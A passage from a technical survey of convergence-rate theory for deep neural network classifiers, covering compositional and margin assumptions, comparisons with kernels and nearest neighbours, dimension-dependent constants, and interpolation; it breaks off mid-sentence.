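A network with N units has about d·N weights and places the boundary to within 1/√N. Its estimation error from n noise-free samples is about d·N/n. Setting the two errors equal gives a rate of (d/n)^(1/3), so the exponent is 1/3 for every d. In *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks*, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2021) proved lower bounds showing that the optimal rate for such boundaries is essentially independent of dimension. They also proved that networks trained with the hinge loss nearly attain this rate.

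The Barron condition becomes more demanding as d grows, though. Ordinary smoothness guarantees it only when the function has roughly d/2 derivatives. A boundary that smooth already has a hard-margin exponent β/(β + d − 1) of about 1/3, so the Barron rate offers no improvement there. It helps with rougher functions that vary along only a few directions, which also satisfy the condition.

*Sharp Rate of Convergence for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* goes further and assumes that the Bayes classifier is a ReLU network, called the teacher. A second network, the student, learns from the teacher's data. The excess risk falls as n^(−2/3), up to logarithms and a factor that may depend on d, whether the student minimises the hinge loss or the number of errors. If the student class contains the teacher, there is no approximation error, and only the estimation error (W/n)^((α+1)/(α+2)) remains. With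 W fixed, α = 1 gives the exponent 2/3. α = 1 is natural because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and so typically crosses zero at a steady slope.

No method can do better for α = 1, even with one input and a single threshold to find. By the earlier bump argument, a shift of the threshold by δ can go undetected unless n·δ³ is well above 1, so an excess risk of order n^(−2/3) remains.

| Assumption | Case | Exponent | Data factor for a tenfold reduction |
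|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth η only | d = 3,072, β = 1, α = 1 | 0.00065 | 10^1537 |
| Inputs near a surface | dimension 20, β = 1, α = 1 | 0.087 | 320 billion |
| Staged η | d* = 4, β = 1, α = 1 | 0.286 | 3,200 |
| Barron boundary | noise-free labels | 0.333 | 1,000 |
| Additive boundary | β = 2, α = 1 | 0.571 | 56 |
| Teacher network | α = 1 | 0.667 | 32 |

The fastest rates come from the strongest assumptions, and they omit the prefactors. For a teacher network with ten million weights, for example, the bound is useful only when the sample size is well above ten million.

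### Which assumptions separate networks from kernels

Kernel methods, such as support vector machines, base their predictions on how similar a new input is to each training example. A structural assumption that helps kernel methods as much as networks cannot explain why networks do better. The assumption that inputs are low-dimensional has this limitation, because Thomas Hamm and Ingo Steinwart proved in 2020 that support vector machines also adapt to data of low intrinsic dimension. The cell-counting argument suggests why, since any method that averages over nearby examples benefits when the data occupy fewer cells.

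Composition is different, at least in regression, where the aim is to estimate a function's values. Many kernel regression methods are linear estimators, whose predictions for fixed inputs are weighted sums of the observed outputs. *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* (2019) traces the weakness of linear estimators to the convex hull of the target class, the set of all weighted averages of its members. The expected squared error of a linear estimator is its squared bias plus a variance that does not depend on the target. The bias is linear in the target, so the squared bias for a weighted average of two targets is at most the larger of their two squared biases. A linear estimator therefore has the same worst-case error over a class as over its convex hull.

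This limits linear estimators when the hull is much richer than the class. For example, a function that varies along one unknown direction is essentially a function of one variable, but averages of such functions over many directions depend on all d inputs. A linear estimator can estimate the original class well only if it also estimates all these averages well, whereas a network can learn the direction in its first layer. *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness* (2019) proves a gap of this kind for targets that apply an affine map and then a function of a few variables. The lower bound for linear estimators gets worse as d grows, while the rate for deep networks depends on the number of variables left after the affine map.

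Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, obtained a related result for Gaussian process regression, whose average prediction is also a linear estimator. If the target is a generalised additive function, meaning a function of a sum of one-variable functions, regression with any mean-zero Gaussian process converges more slowly than the minimax rate by a power of n. *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent* (2020) compares linear estimators with networks trained by noisy gradient descent. Its lower bound for linear estimators approaches n^(−1/2) as d grows, which the paper treats as the curse of dimensionality, although this is much milder than a rate whose exponent is close to zero.

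Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, keep the input dimension fixed and increase the number of stages in the target function. The target is a sawtooth made by composing a triangular function with itself L times. It has 2^(L−1) peaks, but a network with L layers of width two represents it exactly. The paper also studies the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Slowly varying functions are easier to learn with this kernel, and extra layers leave that essentially unchanged. With n training examples, the minimax error over the corresponding class of small networks is at most a polynomial in L divided by n, up to logarithms, whereas the paper states that the kernel needs at least order 4^L examples.

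A direct calculation gives a smaller number of examples. With a suitable penalty, this type of kernel regression can keep waves of frequency up to k. It then estimates about k waves, with a total variance of order k/n. Since k is 2^(L−1) here, a multiple of 2^L examples should be enough. The gap is still exponential. For L = 40, 2^L is about a trillion, while L⁴ is 2.6 million.

But Ganguli and Constantinescu acknowledge that gradient descent also fails to find the sawtooth, even for moderate L, so the polynomial sample size assumes an ideal search over networks. They therefore ran their experiment on sparse parities, which are products of a few inputs equal to 1 or −1. An ordinary two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude below the kernel's. The kernel did as well or better on smooth targets, and they prove that smooth compositional targets show no exponential gap.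 Composition alone is therefore not enough to make the tangent kernel fail, and the target must also be complicated by the standards of a method that favours smooth functions.

All these lower bounds concern squared error in regression, and they do not carry over directly to classification. A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, so its predictions are not linear in the labels and the convex-hull argument does not apply. Even a linear estimator can have a large squared error and still classify well. For example, an estimator that shrinks every value of 2η − 1 to a tenth of its true size still predicts the more likely label at every point.

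### Whether structure explains success or assumes it

A network is a composition of simple functions, so a theorem showing that networks learn such compositions quickly may assume what needs explaining. This objection applies most plainly to the teacher–student result, but it also applies to the staged assumption. Zhang and colleagues defend the staged assumption with the observation from physics that many natural processes act locally at each of a sequence of scales. Hu and colleagues note that nearby pixels are often highly correlated, while distant ones are more independent. These observations make the assumption plausible for images, but they don't show that η for cats and dogs has d* = 4 or any other particular value.

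Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a more general defence. They call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built by composing a number of functions polynomial in d, each depending on at most a small constant number of variables. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property, by rewriting the computation as a circuit of logic gates with only a few inputs each. People recognise cats quickly, so there is presumably an efficient way to compute the answer. The compositional structure would then follow from efficient computability rather than from a special property of photographs.

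They combine this with an earlier approximation theorem. To reach accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters in the worst case, while a deep network that copies the target's structure needs only on the order of d·ε^(−2). Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072 inputs, the first network needs 10^3072 parameters and the second about 307,000.

The defence proves less about learning rates than it may seem to, because the staged theorem needs components that are smooth as well as components that depend on few variables. Andrey Kolmogorov showed in 1957 that every continuous function of d variables is a composition of one-variable functions and sums. In that sense the effective dimension can always be 1. However, the one-variable functions are generally very rough, so the effective smoothness B can be close to zero and the rate no better than before.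 Smoothness is therefore the restrictive part of the assumption, and a circuit of logic gates does not guarantee it.

A learner that can search without limit does not need a smoothness assumption to keep down the number of examples required. There are at most (16(S + D)²)^S circuits with S two-input gates and D input bits. If the labels are noise-free, a learner that found a circuit consistent with all n examples would have an error of about S·log(16(S + D)²)/n. For a million gates and a small colour photograph stored in 24,576 bits, an error of 1% would take about three billion examples. This is far fewer than 10^1537, and the bound applies to every rule that a circuit of this size can compute.

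That search is not feasible in general. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all polynomial-size circuits from examples if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. The compositionally sparse functions include both the labelling of photographs and the functions used in cryptography. Networks can learn to label photographs but cannot learn the cryptographic functions if cryptography is secure, so something beyond compositional sparsity must account for the difference.

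Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity is not sufficient for efficient learning, and they look for subclasses that are easier to learn. One is the staircase functions, such as x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 with inputs equal to 1 or −1. Gradient descent can find the first term, then use it to find the second, and then the third. The product x_1x_2x_3 alone has no simpler term to start from. They also show that a composition is learnable if the learner receives separate training examples for each component, and suggest that step-by-step text gives language models something similar. Image classifiers are usually trained only on the final label, although convolutional layers build in part of the structure by connecting each unit to a small patch of the input.

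*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) repeats the argument for compositional structure from computability and local physical interactions, but adds that efficient representation does not guarantee efficient learning. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) makes a similar objection, "Existence is not emergence", because approximation theory does not show whether training reaches the compositional solution. The same paper finds that training does reach it in a "sweet spot", a narrow range of depth and connectivity, and attributes this partly to a bias in stochastic gradient methods. This finding supports the compositional explanation, but if the range is really so narrow, it is hard to see why networks of so many different shapes classify images well.

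Other recent work responds to the complaint that the theory describes networks nobody uses by analysing more realistic ones. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the usual sparse networks with fully connected ones and obtains a rate that depends on the largest number of inputs to any component. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) limits the size of the weights instead of their number, and shows that composition still eases the curse when the network is heavily overparameterised. Neither paper shows that the data have the assumed structure.

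Danhofer and colleagues discuss two rival explanations, the manifold assumption and the multi-index model. They doubt the manifold assumption because real data can deviate from smooth, simple surfaces, and because the map from an image to its position on the surface may be hard to learn. The second doubt does not apply to averaging over nearby examples, which does not require the map. In the multi-index model, η depends on the input only through a few weighted sums. Theory for this model describes in detail how a network searches for the relevant directions in one phase of training and fits the function along them in another. Most of this theory covers networks with two or three layers under unusual training schemes, and small changes such as reusing examples can alter the number of samples required.

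Compositional structure is also harder to test than either alternative. A single function usually has many decompositions, which differ in their smoothness and in their numbers of stages and variables. The staged bound holds for whichever decomposition gives the fastest rate. Nobody knows a decomposition of η for a real image problem, so an exponent of 0.286 for photographs is consistent with the theory but not predicted by it.

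## Guarantees when the classes are well separated

People label most photographs without hesitation, which suggests that η is usually close to 0 or 1. This is easier to observe than whether η is a composition of simple functions, which nobody can tell from looking at photographs. Several theorems give faster rates when the classes are separated in this way. In some of them the exponent no longer depends on d, and in others the error falls faster than 1/n.

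### Clear labels and empty borders

"Well separated" can mean that labels are rarely ambiguous, which corresponds to a large noise exponent α. It can also mean that few inputs lie close to the boundary. Kim and colleagues measure this second property with a margin exponent γ, which Ingo Steinwart and Andreas Christmann had used for support vector machines. It is at least 1, and for all small ε

P(X lies within ε of the boundary) ≤ C·ε^γ.

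Evenly spread inputs have γ = 1. With γ = 10, halving the distance to the boundary cuts the bound on the probability that an input lies within that distance about a thousandfold. An infinite γ means that no inputs lie within some fixed distance of the boundary.

Neither property implies the other. If inputs are evenly spread and η jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the boundary, α is infinite but γ is only 1. If instead a gap with no inputs surrounds the boundary, and η starts at 1/2 on each edge of the gap and moves away at a steady slope, γ is infinite but α is only 1.

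α and γ are linked when η has bounded slope. For an input within ε of the boundary, η then differs from 1/2 by at most a constant multiple of ε, so γ ≥ α when α ≥ 1. Therefore, η must change gradually for confident human labels to be evidence that few inputs lie near the boundary.

Kim and colleagues define the boundary as the set where η equals 1/2. That set can be empty when η jumps, and the condition would then hold for any distribution of inputs. Their theorem makes sense only if "boundary" means the surface between the two regions of the Bayes classifier, as it does in their proof.

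### How the input dimension fades

For a boundary of smoothness β, Kim and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest average hinge loss has the rate exponent

β(α + 1) / (β(α + 2) + (d − 1)(α + 1)/γ),

with (log³ n)/n in place of 1/n. The only change from their earlier theorem is that d − 1 becomes (d − 1)/γ. A network with W weights still places the boundary to within δ, of order W^(−β/(d−1)), but a strip of that width now has probability δ^γ instead of δ. The proof also needs a stronger approximation result. The network must match the Bayes classifier exactly outside the strip, since the distribution may crowd its inputs just beyond the edge.

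As γ grows, the exponent approaches (α + 1)/(α + 2), which does not depend on d or β. The table uses β = 2 and α = 1, and the data factor is again how many times larger the sample must be to cut the bound to a tenth.

| γ | Exponent, d = 11 | Data factor | Exponent, d = 3,072 | Data factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.154 | 3.2 million | 0.00065 | 10^1537 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 100 | 0.0064 | 10^155 |
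| 1,000 | 0.664 | 32 | 0.329 | 1,100 |
| ∞ | 0.667 | 32 | 0.667 | 32 |

A margin exponent of γ = 10 removes most of the curse of dimensionality in dimension d = 11. It barely helps for small colour photographs, because γ has to be comparable with (d − 1)/β before d stops mattering. For these photographs, γ would have to be in the thousands, which is hard to distinguish from an actual gap between the classes.

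A gap between the classes removes d from the exponent of n in the error bound, but not from the prefactor. If no input lies within g of the boundary, a network only has to locate the boundary to within g, which takes about g^(−(d−1)/β) weights. This number does not grow with n, so only the estimation error remains, and it still depends on the number of weights. With g = 0.1 and β = 2, ignoring constants, the network needs 100,000 weights when d = 11 and about 10^1535 when d = 3,072.

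Other methods have the same sample requirement. Suppose each cell of side g^(1/β), with β at least 1, has a small cluster of inputs in its middle. A boundary of smoothness β can pass above or below each cluster independently while staying about g away from all of them. A learner must see an example from most clusters to label them, so in the worst case any method needs about g^(−(d−1)/β) examples.

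Kim and colleagues looked for evidence of a large γ in CIFAR10. They paired five random cat photographs with five dog photographs and blended each pair in varying proportions. The blends with 30% to 70% dog looked unrealistic, so they concluded that real photographs lie away from the boundary. This is weak evidence, because blending photographs of two different cats also gives an unrealistic image, although no class boundary need lie between them. The true boundary may also pass close to real photographs in directions that the blends don't cover.

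### Cross-entropy with nearly certain labels

Kim and colleagues have a companion theorem for the logistic loss. Its exponent is

r = β / (β + (d − 1)/γ),

the value that the hinge-loss theorem gives for infinite α. The theorem requires extreme class probabilities as well as the margin condition. Let u_n = ((log³ n)/n)^r. Up to constants, η must lie within u_n of 0 or 1 for all but a fraction u_n of inputs. The excess risk is then at most of order u_n·log n.

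When the labels are almost certain, the bound on excess classification error is linear in the excess logistic loss, instead of growing with its square root as it usually does. Where η is almost 1, the lowest possible expected loss is almost 0, while a network that predicts the wrong label has an expected loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. Each unit of excess classification error therefore adds at least a fixed amount of excess logistic loss.

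The requirement tightens as n grows. With β = 2, d = 11 and γ = 10, r is 2/3. At a million examples, η must be within about 0.02 of 0 or 1 for all but 2% of inputs. At a billion, both tolerances fall to about 0.04%. If annotators mislabel 1% of cat photographs at random, the condition can hold at the first sample size but fails at the second. A fixed distribution satisfies the condition at every n only if η is exactly 0 or 1 almost everywhere. The theorem therefore applies mainly to noise-free labels, though it tolerates some noise at moderate sample sizes.

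Small positive probabilities cause problems for this loss in general. *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification* (Bos and Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) points out that the risk can be infinite if a network assigns probability zero to a class that sometimes occurs.

In their 2024 paper on the logistic loss, Zhang and colleagues drop the requirement that probabilities be extreme. They combine a noise exponent with a margin exponent, and when both are infinite they obtain a rate of (log n)/n, with no d in the exponent. This is possible because the network's outputs are bounded. Suppose η is always below 0.3 or above 0.7, so the log-odds are beyond ±0.85. A network with outputs restricted to between −0.85 and 0.85 then minimises the expected logistic loss by outputting one of those two values at every point. Its output then shows only whether η is above or below 1/2, as it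 would with the hinge loss. For noise-free labels, Zhang and colleagues also announced in 2025 that both the excess risk and the excess logistic risk reach 1/n up to logarithms, with the proof to follow in a separate paper.

### What it takes to beat 1/n

A simple voting rule shows why still faster rates are possible. Suppose |2η − 1| is at least δ wherever inputs occur, and η has slope at most ℓ. Two inputs with different Bayes labels are then at least δ/ℓ apart. If the learner divides the cube into cells of diameter less than δ/ℓ, all inputs in a cell have the same Bayes label, which the learner estimates by a majority vote among the cell's examples. For a cell of probability p, the vote is wrong with probability about exp(−c·n·p·δ²).

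If every occupied cell has at least some fixed probability, the total error falls exponentially in n. If rare cells are allowed, one may have a probability of about 1/n and contain no examples, which leaves an error of order 1/n. Separation alone therefore gives a rate of 1/n, and a faster rate requires a minimum probability for every occupied cell. Audibert and Tsybakov's faster-than-1/n rates likewise required an input density bounded away from zero.

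The number of cells grows exponentially with d. With δ = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, eleven inputs already need about two billion cells.

### Arbitrarily fast rates for networks

Before 2025, the exponential rates for networks under a hard margin covered only the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the weights barely move during training. *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers under the Hard Margin* (Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) treats ordinary fully connected networks. The learner minimises the squared error between the network's output and labels of ±1, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of |w|^p over all weights w. With p = 2, this penalty is the common practice of weight decay. Among the minimisers, the learner picks the one whose largest weight is smallest.

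The proof compares the trained weights with the best weights, which minimize the expected loss. If the two are close enough, the networks' outputs differ by less than the margin at most inputs, so their labels agree there. The probability that they are not close enough falls exponentially in n, at a rate that depends on a flatness constant F (written r in the paper). At a distance t from the best weights, the expected loss must exceed its minimum by at least K·t^F. When F is large, the loss can be very flat near its minimum, and chance variation in the training data can then move the trained weights far from the best ones.

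The approximation error is then the main obstacle, and smoothness controls it. For networks that use tanh or the sigmoid in place of the ReLU, Tepakbong and colleagues assume a hard margin and an η with β continuous derivatives. With p = 2, the excess risk is of order n^(−r) for every

r < β / (F²·d·(6d − 1)).

Because β can be arbitrarily large, r can be too. But the smoothness condition depends on d. For tanh networks with this penalty, F is at least 2, because a smooth function rises no faster than quadratically from its minimum. Guaranteeing even r = 1 therefore requires η to have more than 2,860 derivatives with eleven inputs and more than about 226 million with 3,072.

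ReLU networks need a less familiar assumption, which the paper calls distribution-adapted smoothness. It requires that a network of width W_0, up to a logarithmic factor, can approximate 2η − 1 with a root-mean-square error over the input distribution of at most a constant times W_0^(−2β/d). The network's depth must also grow more slowly than β. ReLU networks this shallow cannot approximate curved functions at this rate when the inputs are evenly spread, so the inputs must be concentrated where η is simple.

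The paper gives four examples of suitable distributions, but two of them need extreme conditions to reach the fast rates. In one, η can be any function with two continuous derivatives, provided the inputs lie on a fractal of low enough dimension. With eleven inputs and F = 2, a rate of 1/n requires a dimension below 0.002, which is hardly more than a set of isolated points. In the other, the possible inputs form a discrete list. For the same rate, the total probability of all inputs outside the N most common has to fall like N^(−1040).

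The argument also has a gap, because the paper proves that K and F exist for a network of fixed size but then treats both as constant even though the theorem's networks grow with n. If the valley flattens as the networks grow, the rate is slower than stated.

### Why the hard-margin cap still stands

These results are consistent with the hard-margin cap of β/(β + d − 1) for boundary fragments. That bound assumes only that the boundary is smooth, and its proof allows η to jump where inputs are dense on both sides. When η has bounded slope, a hard margin forces a gap between the classes, so such a jump is impossible. In the ReLU version, a second assumption rules out jumps where inputs are dense. A ReLU network can approximate a jump across a flat boundary arbitrarily closely, but only with weights that grow without limit, and the theorem requires the best-fitting weights to stay bounded.

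Tepakbong and colleagues also state lower bounds that match their exponents for a hard margin and for α of at least 2, and they conclude that the rates cannot improve. For a hard margin, the bounds no longer match once the exponent exceeds 1. The proof then uses a single cell with probability of order 1/n whose more likely label is unknown, as in the voting example. This gives a lower bound of order 1/n, which is larger than the one they state. No method can therefore guarantee a rate faster than 1/n over their whole class of distributions. The faster rates hold for each distribution separately, with constants that depend on the distribution.

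They trained convolutional networks on two classes from CIFAR10 and on T-shirts and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. In both cases the distribution of outputs suggested a finite noise exponent α rather than a hard margin. For finite α, their bound on r approaches at most min(1, α/2)/F, so with F = 2 it never exceeds 1/2.

### An exponential rate for an exact teacher

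A network of fixed size that can represent 2η − 1 exactly has no approximation error. Tepakbong and colleagues show that in this case, under a hard margin, the excess risk falls exponentially with the sample size n, provided the penalty is also exponentially small. The earlier teacher–student rate of n^(−2/3) applied to α = 1, where η passes gradually through 1/2 among the inputs, whereas a hard margin excludes inputs with η near 1/2.

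The constants are discouraging. The excess risk is at most a large multiple of exp(−b·n), plus a smaller term, with

b = K²·(δ/2^L)^(2F) / (288·Λ^(2F)).

L is the number of layers, and Λ measures how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the weights. The paper bounds Λ by a quantity that grows like the L-th power of the width. For a network with two inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and one output, with K = 1, δ = 0.5, F = 2 and the best weights no larger than 1, that bound gives a b of about 4 × 10^(−37), so the exponential has no visible effect until n reaches about 10^36. The width in this formula is at least the input dimension d, so b also depends on d, through a power of at least 2FL.

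### Nearest neighbours gain from separation too

Methods other than networks also achieve fast rates when the classes are well separated. Tepakbong and colleagues acknowledge that older methods already achieve exponential rates when η is smooth and the margin is hard, which makes their own polynomial rates for the same setting "far weaker". One such method is the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the majority label of the k closest training examples. Kamalika Chaudhuri and Sanjoy Dasgupta proved an exponential rate for it in 2014.

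Yang, Shafaei and Lan (2026), in *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin*, study a condition between Tsybakov's and the hard margin:

P(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ a·exp(−b·t^(−c)).

Ambiguous inputs may exist, but they become exponentially rare as η approaches 1/2. Suppose η has smoothness β of at most 1, and every ball of radius ρ around an input has probability of at least a constant times ρ^m, where m is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs. The excess risk is then at most of order

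exp(−C·n^(c/(c + 2 + m/β))).

A short calculation gives the theorem's exponent. For an input with |η − 1/2| = t, useful neighbours lie within a distance of about t^(1/β), and there are about n·t^(m/β) of them. A vote among them fails with probability about exp(−n·t^(2+m/β)). The probability that an input has |η − 1/2| < t is about exp(−t^(−c)). Setting these two probabilities equal gives the exponent.

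The near-exponential bound decreases slowly with n. With c = 1, β = 1 and m = 11, it is exp(−C·n^(1/14)). At a million examples, n^(1/14) is only 2.7, and with C = 1 and no prefactor, the bound drops below 1/n only when n passes about 3 × 10^24. Yang and colleagues also derive a near-exponential phase at moderate sample sizes under the ordinary noise condition. The phase is longer when a is larger or b is smaller, but a larger a raises the prefactor and a smaller b slows the exponential decay. In either case, with the prefactor from their main theorem, the bound stays above 1 throughout the phase and so provides no guarantee there.

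With a hard margin, where |η − 1/2| is always above t, their rate is exp(−C·n) with C proportional to t^(2+m/β). This improves on Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's constant by replacing the input dimension with m. If η is always below 0.1 or above 0.9 and β is 1, t is 0.4. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, the exponential takes effect at about 150,000 examples for m = 11, 570 million for m = 20 and 10^1223 for m = 3,072.

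When the boundary is smooth, the same gap can still help networks more than it helps nearest neighbours. If inputs fill the cube except for a gap of width g around the boundary, nearest neighbours need an example within about g of every input, or roughly g^(−d) examples. A network can approximate a boundary of smoothness β to within g using only about g^(−(d−1)/β) weights. With g = 0.1, d = 11 and β = 2, nearest neighbours need roughly 100 billion examples, while the network needs about 100,000 weights.

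## Constants, network size and training

A rate exponent doesn't show how large the constants in the bound are, how large a network the bound requires, or whether any training procedure finds that network. The constants alone can make a rate useless. For example, the exponential rate for an exact teacher has no visible effect until n reaches about 10^36.

### Constants that grow with the dimension

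Shen and colleagues point out that many regression bounds for networks have the optimal exponent but a prefactor of order a^d, for some a of at least 2. The only exceptions they found need networks whose size grows exponentially with d. When d = 50, a bound of 2^d·n^(−1/2) is about 10^12 at a million examples, even though its exponent doesn't depend on d. Excess risk never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative until n passes 2^100, or about 10^30.

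Constants that grow exponentially with the input dimension d can come from how a proof builds the approximating network. A common construction fits a polynomial in each cell of a grid and blends neighbouring polynomials smoothly. Up to 2^d of these pieces overlap at a single input, and the proof adds up their errors.

Shen and colleagues use networks that are nearly constant on each cell, which removes the need for blending. If η has smoothness β and λ is the constant in its smoothness condition, a network with width of order N and depth of order M approximates η to within

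18·√d·λ·(NM)^(−2β/d)

on average. The prefactor grows only like √d, but the method has a price. A constant cannot follow the slope of η within a cell, so smoothness above 1 brings no benefit. The network may also be badly wrong in thin strips between cells, and the proof can ignore these strips only because it assumes that the inputs have a density. The networks are also extremely deep. For small colour photographs and a million examples, the version for squared error has about 12,000 layers.

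The constant also depends on the loss. For β = 1, it is of order d for the hinge loss and d² for squared error. For the exponential loss it grows like exp(√d), a factor that alone is about 10^24 for small colour photographs. Shen and colleagues trace this to the steepness of the exponential loss, whose slope reaches e^B when outputs can be as large as B. They let B grow with √d, the distance between opposite corners of the cube. Their target function is already cut off at a fixed level, so clipping the network's outputs at the same level should remove this growth.

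For the ordinary logistic loss, their method gives only a bound of order 1/log n, so halving the bound requires squaring the sample size. They get a bound that shrinks as a power of n by changing the loss so that it stops falling once a prediction is confident enough.

A polynomial prefactor helps little while d remains in the exponent. Converting the squared-error bound to a classification bound requires taking a square root, which gives d·n^(−1/(d+2)) for β = 1. The table compares this bound with three others at d = 50, ignoring any further constants.

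| Bound at d = 50 | Value at a million examples | Sample size at which it falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| d·n^(−1/2) | 0.05 | 2,500 |
| 2^d·n^(−1/2) | 10^12 | 10^30 |
| d·n^(−1/(d+2)) | 38 | 10^88 |
| 2^d·n^(−1/(d+2)) | 9 × 10^14 | 10^783 |

The third bound needs far more data than the second, even though its constant is only 50. When a bound shrinks as n^(-r) with sample size n, offsetting a factor of 50 takes 50^(1/r) times as much data, which is a large increase when r is small. Constants that are polynomial in d are useful mainly when a structural assumption has already removed d from the exponent.

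Shen and colleagues provide such a combination for inputs near a surface of dimension m, and *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) does the same for regression. The proof by Shen and colleagues first compresses the inputs to about m·log(d/ε)/ε² dimensions, for some ε below 1, in a way that nearly preserves distances. Their theorem uses this dimension instead of m. With m = 20 and d = 3,072, it is at least 160, ignoring constants. Replacing 20 with 160 in the earlier calculation lowers the exponent from 0.087 to 0.012.

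Their exponent for the hinge loss without a noise condition also needs correcting. They state β/(0.75d + 2β), which cannot hold because it is larger than the minimax exponent β/(2β + d). The mistake probably comes from their entropy bound, which grows only logarithmically with depth. The bound that Kim and colleagues use is proportional to depth, and the difference is large for networks with thousands of layers. With the factor of depth restored, balancing the two errors gives β/(2β + d), up to logarithms, and the constants remain polynomial in d.

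### More weights than examples

The network sizes in these theorems depend on n, β and α, of which a practitioner knows only n. Held-out data can guide the choice, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but the recommended networks would still be very different from those in use. In the eleven-dimensional example with a smooth boundary, the best network had about 41,000 non-zero weights for a million examples. By contrast, a single dense layer from 3,072 inputs to 1,000 units has about three million weights, 42 times the number of training images in SVHN. The estimation error in the theorems is a power of W/n, so it exceeds 1 whenever there are more weights than examples.

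Counting weights overstates the richness of a network class, because different weights can produce the same function. The function stays the same if we double all the weights into a ReLU unit and halve those out of it, or if we reorder the units in a layer. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that such rescalings and reorderings are essentially the only symmetries of this kind. For a network with S weights and H units that allow rescaling, the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class to within δ grows like δ^(−(S−H)) instead of δ^(−S). A matching lower bound shows that this exponent is exact for any fixed architecture.

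The saving is tiny for a wide network. With 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, S is about 4.1 million and H is 2,000, so the exponent falls by 0.05%. Since no better count of the whole class is possible, any explanation of why such networks generalise must address which networks in the class training selects.

### Networks that fit every label

Large networks often reach zero training error, even when some labels are wrong, but this alone does not guarantee low error on new data. *Global Minima of DNNs* (Mücke and Steinwart, 2019) shows that among sufficiently large networks that fit the data perfectly, some have very good statistical guarantees and others fail as badly as possible.

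Any classifier, good or bad, can be made to fit every training label by adding a narrow spike at each training example it gets wrong. If the inputs have a density, the spikes can be so narrow that a new input almost never lands on one, so the error on new inputs barely changes. A ReLU network can form each spike with about 2d units, so a large enough network can fit every training label and have either low or high error on new inputs.

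Some simple methods fit every label and still learn at the best rate. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting*, proved this for nearest-neighbour rules whose weights grow without limit as the distance to an example shrinks. An example's own label outweighs all the others at its exact location, but a short distance away the prediction is an ordinary average over k neighbours. *Statistical Optimality of Interpolated Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2018) gives the excess risk of such a rule as order n^(−β(α+1)/(2β+d)), which is the rate of the plug-in classifiers described earlier for densities bounded away from zero. The rule achieves this rate with k of order n^(2β/(2β+d)). With β = 1, a million examples and 3,072 input dimensions, that is about one neighbour, so the rule does almost no averaging at realistic sample sizes.

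These results depend on how the inputs are distributed. Michael Kohler and Adam Krzyżak proved in 2021 that a regression estimate that fits the training data exactly cannot, in general, reach the minimax rate if the input distribution is arbitrary. For a classification example, suppose the input takes one of n equally likely values, and η is 0.9 at all of them. About 37% of the values appear exactly once in the training data. At each of these, a classifier that fits the data must repeat the observed label, which is the less probable one a tenth of the time. This adds 0.37 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.03, to the error however large n is. A learner that averages over neighbouring values avoids the problem.

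Researchers call overfitting "tempered" when noisy labels cause a lasting excess error but the classifier still does much better than guessing. The one-nearest-neighbour rule is the classic example. If noise flips 10% of otherwise predictable labels, its error approaches 18%, compared with 10% for the Bayes classifier. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that networks can behave similarly when the inputs are strings of bits, a teacher network produces the labels and noise flips a fixed fraction of them. The results cover the smallest network that fits all the labels and a typical one among those that fit.

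A counting argument limits how much label noise can harm the smallest network that fits all the training labels. If noise flips a tenth of n labels, specifying which ones takes about 0.47n bits, so this network should need about 0.47n bits more than the teacher. If the teacher is small compared with n, there are roughly 2^(0.47n) networks of this size. A given network with error p on noisy labels fits all n examples with probability (1 − p)^n. It is therefore very unlikely that any network with p above 1 − 2^(−0.47), or about 0.28, fits them all, so the smallest network's error on new noisy labels is at most about 28%. The input dimension affects this bound only through the size of the teacher.

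*Deep lifts* (2026) allows several classes and lets an adversary corrupt up to a fixed number of labels in any way. Its guarantees also convert into tempered-overfitting results. None of these theorems identifies which network gradient descent finds among those that fit the training data. Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin conjectured in 2021 that having more weights than training examples leads gradient descent to solutions that fit the data and are simple in some implicit sense.

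### Gradient descent on many small networks

Most of the rates so far apply to an exact minimiser of the error count or of a surrogate loss, which nobody computes for a deep network. Kohler, Krzyżak and their co-authors have proved classification rates for networks trained by gradient descent.

Kohler, Krzyżak and Walter (2024), in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized convolutional neural network*, assume that η is the average of one function over all windows of κ by κ pixels in the image. The function has smoothness between 1/2 and 1. The classifier is a weighted sum of many small convolutional networks running in parallel. Their inner weights start at random values and their outer weights, which combine the networks, start at zero. Gradient descent then minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the outer weights. The excess risk is at most of order

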